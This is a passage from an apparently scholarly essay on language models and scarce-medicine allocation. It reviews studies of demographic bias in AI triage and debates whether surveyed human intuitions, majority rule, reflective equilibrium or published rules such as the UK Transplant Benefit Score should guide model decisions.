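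Telling the models to ignore demographics was less reliable than removing the information. The instruction made Gemini treat women and men more equally, but its levels still differed in 11.7% of pairs. In GPT-4.1 Nano, the share of pairs with different levels rose from 9.9% to 38.1%.

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven older models on a small public sample from the same hospital. They created 12 versions of each patient by combining two sexes with six racial groups. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet rated women as more urgent than men, the opposite of what DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did in the other test. The largest gap was in GPT-4o mini, which rated Native Hawaiian women about two-thirds of a level more urgent than White men on a five-level scale.

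Lee and colleagues write that every model gave White men the lowest priority, but in their published averages only three of the seven did, and one of those, Claude 3 Sonnet, ranked Asian men equally low. GPT-4o gave the lowest priority to American Indian patients of both sexes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of race or sex. The direction of bias in one model is therefore weak evidence of its direction in another, even when the same company made both.

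Results also differ on whether reasoning helps. Asking models to think step by step generally reduced demographic differences in tests by Lee and colleagues. In *EQUITRIAGE*, it made four of the five models more likely to give the two versions of a case different levels and lowered all five models' agreement with hospital staff.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, a product that people use directly, and found no significant effect of race or sex. The product rated urgency too low for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The sample was too small to show whether race matters, since the data are compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage. Mentioning that family or friends had played down the symptoms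 had a clear effect. The recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases when the prompt included this detail, compared with 3.3% when it didn't.

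## Whether human intuitions are the right standard

Much of the research on models and scarcity uses people's answers as a benchmark. Disagreeing with those answers is a fault in a model only if they are a good standard of fairness. The argument that a model should allocate as people think fair has four premises:

1. No allocation is provably correct, so the judgments of the people affected carry authority.
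2. Survey answers represent those judgments.
3. The judgments are stable enough to aim at.
4. Matching them means reproducing them.

The argument needs all four, although a weaker conclusion may survive if one of them is only partly true.

### Popular rules that ethicists reject

When one patient has the greater need but giving the organ to another would produce more total benefit, no calculation can settle who should get it. It seems reasonable to ask the people who will live with the result. There is also a practical reason to ask them. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) argue in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* that allocation rules in a democracy won't last without majority support.

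A survey of 1,267 people in Switzerland covered donor kidneys, hospital beds in an epidemic, and hip replacements. For kidneys, 83.8% of lay people considered it fair to treat the sickest first, and 69.5% considered a waiting list fair. Persad and colleagues reject both rules. They argue that giving a liver to the patient who is sickest now can be unjust to someone with a progressive disease who will be worse off later, and that if livers stay scarce, saving the first patient always means another patient goes without one. Waiting lists, they argue, favor people with money and connections, who can join early or join several lists at once.

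Respondents may not have thought of these effects when they rated the rules. But ethicists also rely on popular intuition. Persad and colleagues would give people aged roughly 15 to 40 the best chance of treatment, and they cite surveys in which people considered an adolescent's death worse than an infant's. They also give reasons, such as the education and care an adolescent has already received. Critics reply that this priority system discriminates unfairly against children.

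Two of the same ethicists helped write the best-known guidance for the pandemic, *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020). The guidance puts saving lives and years of life above other values, and supports treating the sickest first only when that serves the same aim. It also allows a hospital to take a ventilator from one patient to save another with better prospects, which Buckwalter and Peterson's participants tended to oppose. It calls for authorities to set guidelines in advance so that doctors don't have to rely on intuition "in the heat of the moment".

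However, experts and the public sometimes agree. Keßler and Krumpal found that their participants' emphasis on survival chances and age broadly matched international triage recommendations. Not all professionals share the ethicists' view, either. In the Swiss survey, 74.5% of family doctors considered it fair to give kidneys to the sickest first.

### Livers for heavy drinkers

Public opinion and professional ethics clash most sharply over liver transplants for people whose drinking damaged their liver. *Liver Transplantation for Alcoholic Liver Disease* describes how members of the public in Oregon ranked 714 disorders and treatments. They put liver transplants 695th for patients with alcoholic liver disease and 364th for other patients. But the American Medical Association (AMA), in *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources*, rules out considering whether patients contributed to their illness.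 Hulsbergen and colleagues point out that a patient's lifestyle does not affect the right to treatment for cancer or heart disease.

*Should alcoholics compete equally for liver transplantation?* agrees with the public. It proposes giving lower priority to patients whose livers failed because of untreated alcoholism, and it blames them for not getting treatment rather than for the addiction. It also questions whether the public would keep supporting transplantation if these patients received more than half of the available livers.

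Later evidence weakens the argument about public support. *Public and professional attitudes to transplanting alcoholic patients* (2007) reports no robust evidence that public unease greatly affects donation. It also reports that patients with alcoholic liver disease do at least as well after a transplant as other patients. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a return to drinking destroys far fewer transplanted livers than doctors had feared, and public opinion has become more supportive.

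Future drinking can matter for reasons other than blame. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* calls a return to drinking the strongest available predictor of death after a transplant. Average results can still be good because transplant teams try to select patients who are unlikely to relapse. In the paper's survey of 172 UK adults, 76.5% would give priority to patients with lower predicted alcohol use. Most would also give priority to patients who had drunk less in the past.

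Another part of the survey suggests that people were not simply punishing bad behavior. One group read about a patient whose immune system made a new liver twice as likely to fail. The other read about a patient whose risk was doubled because they were less likely to take the necessary medication. In the first group, 91.9% agreed that the patient should have lower priority, compared with 69.8% in the second. If people had wanted to punish, the second figure should have been higher, although the second patient had not yet done anything wrong.

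The dispute over drinkers is therefore partly about whether they waste livers, a factual question that a majority can get wrong. It is also about whether people should bear the consequences of their own choices, a moral question on which ethicists can offer arguments but no proof. They argue that addiction weakens control, that genes affect who develops liver disease, and that losing a transplant is too harsh a penalty for drinking. A model that copied the Oregon ranking could reproduce a factual mistake along with a moral view. The newer models that left the kidney cases about blame to chance were closer to the AMA's position than to the majority's.

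### Who answers and who waits

Most people who answer surveys about organ allocation are not waiting for an organ themselves. Englschalk, Eser and colleagues (2018), in *Benefit in liver transplantation*, asked 502 people in Munich whether a liver should go to the most urgent patient or to the one with the best prospects. The most common answer, given by 36.8%, was to lean toward the patient with the best prospects. Among people who had received a liver or were waiting for one, 34.7% wanted an even balance and 24.5% chose urgency, more than in the other groups.

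Patients were also more reluctant to take anyone off the waiting list. Respondents overall most often accepted removal when the risk of dying within a year of the transplant reached 70% to 80%, but patients most often did so only at 90% to 100%.

Englschalk and colleagues conclude that patients favored treating the sickest first, but their data show only that patients gave urgency more weight than others did. Patients' odds of leaning toward urgency were 2.7 times those of people without a medical connection, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.05 to 6.9 times. Most of the patients had already received a liver transplant, and the survey couldn't include people who died waiting.

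If people's judgments carry authority because the decision affects them, it would be odd to discount patients, whom it affects most, for having too much at stake to be impartial. But researchers who include more patients must also decide how much weight to give their answers. Suppose 80% of patients and 40% of everyone else favor urgency. Overall support is 44% if patients make up a tenth of the sample, but 60% if researchers weight the two groups equally. Whether a majority favors urgency then depends on the weighting, which the survey can't justify.

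Emanuel and colleagues suggest involving patients in a different way, by having them help set the rules alongside clinicians and public officials.

### From first answers to considered judgments

People's answers can change with the wording, as in the disease problem, and over time, as with drinkers. *One and done?* cites a review of 15 studies on organ allocation that found conflicting public preferences and no broad consensus on how to balance them. A defender of human intuition can reply that models should follow people's considered judgments, not their first reactions.

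The political philosopher John Rawls described a way to reach such judgments, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and revises the judgments or the principles until they fit together. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* describes the wide version of the method, in which both must also fit with background theories, such as theories of human behavior. The judgments, principles and theories can all be revised.

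Suppose a woman thinks heavy drinkers should wait longer for a liver because people should bear the consequences of their choices. She then realizes the same principle would put smokers with heart disease at the back of the line, which seems cruel to her. She also learns that addiction weakens control. She could change her mind about drinkers, accept the conclusion about smokers, or limit the principle to choices people fully control.

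The method does not determine which of these she should do. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* notes that it is unclear when to revise a theory and when to revise an intuition. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) adds that the method provides nothing like an algorithm for moral decisions. Two careful people could therefore start from the same judgments and reach different conclusions.

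The collective version of the method starts with the public's values and tests them against a range of ethical theories. Researchers can gather these values through interviews, for example. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) defend this approach for driverless cars in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They argue that policymakers should consider public preferences but not let them determine policy directly.

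*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares reflective equilibrium to the training of language models. It matches the text used in early training with people's initial judgments, human ratings of the model's answers with considered judgments, and repeated rounds of critique and revision with the search for coherence. The comparison is rather loose, because a rater can prefer one answer to another without testing that preference against any principle.

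More time to think does not always change people's answers. In the version of the fruit problem about mistaken beliefs, economists who had several weeks to answer responded much like applicants who had five minutes. Researchers could test whether reflection makes judgments about scarce medicine more stable by showing the same people both wordings of a case, giving them the relevant facts and letting them revise their answers. Any remaining disagreement would be better evidence of different values than disagreement in the first answers.

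### Copying the majority or the spread

If considered judgments still conflict, it is unclear what matching them would mean. A model that always follows the majority gives the minority no influence, even when the vote is 51 to 49. Following the majority can also lead to contradictions. If three groups of equal size rank patients A, B and C differently because they care most about different things, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

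| What the group cares about most | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A | B | C |
| Expected benefit | B | C | A |
| Waiting time | C | A | B |

A majority's preferences can be circular even when each person's ranking is consistent. For example, two-thirds of people might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A model that matched the majority on every pair could not turn its answers into a waiting list without contradicting at least one of them.

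A model that copies the spread of opinion preserves minority views but makes a patient's fate depend on chance. If 70% of people would give the only kidney to A and 30% would give it to B, a model that matches this split perfectly gives it to A in 70% of runs and to B in 30%. This is a lottery with unequal chances, and perhaps none of the people surveyed wanted any kind of lottery. The Swiss respondents rated lotteries among the least fair rules.

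A defender could argue that deciding by a draw gives each opinion its proper share of influence over many cases. That may satisfy the people who hold the opinions, but it doesn't help a patient who needs only one kidney and loses.

Compromise is easier when the resource can be divided. If 60% of people would split the 12 doses equally between the two flooded villages and 40% would send 4 to A and 8 to B, the average is 5.2 doses for A and 6.8 for B. Rounding this to 5 and 7 gives both opinions some weight, although nobody proposed that split.

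Pluralistic alignment is research on building models that represent several reasonable views instead of one. Such a model could describe the range of reasonable answers, adopt a viewpoint the user selects, or give each answer as often as a particular population does.

Describing the range of reasonable views suits a model that advises people. An ethics committee could learn from it that urgency favors one patient and expected benefit the other, then make the decision itself. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, including whether it is reasonable to give patients lower priority because they drink. Describing the range also isn't enough when the model itself must allocate a single kidney, because only one patient can receive it.

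If users could choose a model's viewpoint, a hospital could apply its own community's values, but people could still disagree about who should choose. Models may also fail to act on the chosen viewpoint. For example, the 2024 models with an equality persona rarely found the equal division. Matching a population's answers has the problem of the random draw and is also technically difficult. The models that Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned learned to flip coins but often did so in the wrong cases.

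### A public rule that the model only applies

Alternatively, a public body could decide how much each consideration counts and publish the rule, so the model only has to apply it. The United Kingdom has used an explicit formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, to allocate livers since 2018. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score combines 21 facts about the recipient with 7 about the donor to estimate how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one. Early evidence suggests that fewer patients now die waiting, while survival after transplants has stayed about the same.

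The public can examine and challenge a published rule, and a patient who misses out can learn why. The AMA calls for hospitals to explain their policies to the public and to patients they turn down. Persad and colleagues argue that an allocation system is legitimate only if people can understand, discuss and revise it, but they add that a fair procedure does not guarantee a just result. Public intuitions still influence allocation under this approach, but they do so openly when officials write the rule, rather than indirectly through a model's training.

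A rule can still contain hidden judgments. The UK score includes hepatitis C, which can be a sign of past drug injection and is also associated with drinking, so patients' priority may depend partly on behavior that the formula does not mention. People can also manipulate a rule. Persad and colleagues report that some US transplant centers misrepresented how sick their patients were to get them organs.

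A model may also apply a rule badly, as when Claude Fable 5 did not adjust its referrals enough to the stated harm of a missed emergency. Ordinary software can calculate a formula like the UK score, so the language model only has to find the facts in the patient's record, where staff can check them.

### Local justice

A good rule for one resource may be a bad one for another. The political theorist Jon Elster uses the term "local justice" for the way separate institutions, such as transplant agencies and universities, allocate scarce goods by their own principles. In his account, these principles depend partly on the good and partly on who influences the rules, including the governments that control supply, the professionals who select recipients, the claimants and the wider public.

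Allocation rules can vary widely even within medicine. In 2009, according to Persad and colleagues, US rules allocated kidneys mainly by waiting time but gave urgency much more weight for hearts. Emanuel and colleagues consider a queue more acceptable for kidneys than for coronavirus treatment because kidney patients can survive without a transplant. Switzerland gives organs first to patients whose lives are in immediate danger and then to those who would benefit most, but in a pandemic its rules also allow priority for health workers and other essential workers.

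Lay people in the Swiss survey rated the allocation principles similarly for kidneys, hospital beds and hip replacements, while family doctors' ratings varied across the three. A model trained on lay answers might therefore learn one general preference and miss distinctions that matter to the people who run each service.

A local rule can still be unfair. In the 1960s, a dialysis policy in Seattle favored parents and churchgoers, and critics objected that it left no place for unconventional people. Keßler and Krumpal's participants also favored parents, so copying public opinion could bring back part of that policy.

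### Why consistency is necessary but not sufficient

Whichever standard a model follows, it should treat patients the same way when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. People's considered judgments are about the patients, not the order of their names, and an ethical principle or public rule gives the same result whenever the relevant facts are the same. A model that copies the spread of human opinion may give different answers on different runs, but each patient's chance of selection should be the same under every equivalent wording.

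Requiring a model to answer consistently across framings can conflict with copying people's first answers. A model that reproduced people's answers to both versions of the disease problem would match their distribution perfectly but also show a large framing effect. To be consistent, it would have to depart from people's answers to at least one version, and the survey does not show which.

Consistency is not sufficient, because a model that always gave the kidney to the richer patient could pass every test of rewording. Emanuel and colleagues accept many reasonable ways to balance saving more lives against saving more years of life, but say hospitals must consistently apply the one they choose. They also hold that wealth should not determine who lives or dies, but that conclusion depends on a moral judgment about wealth, not on consistency.
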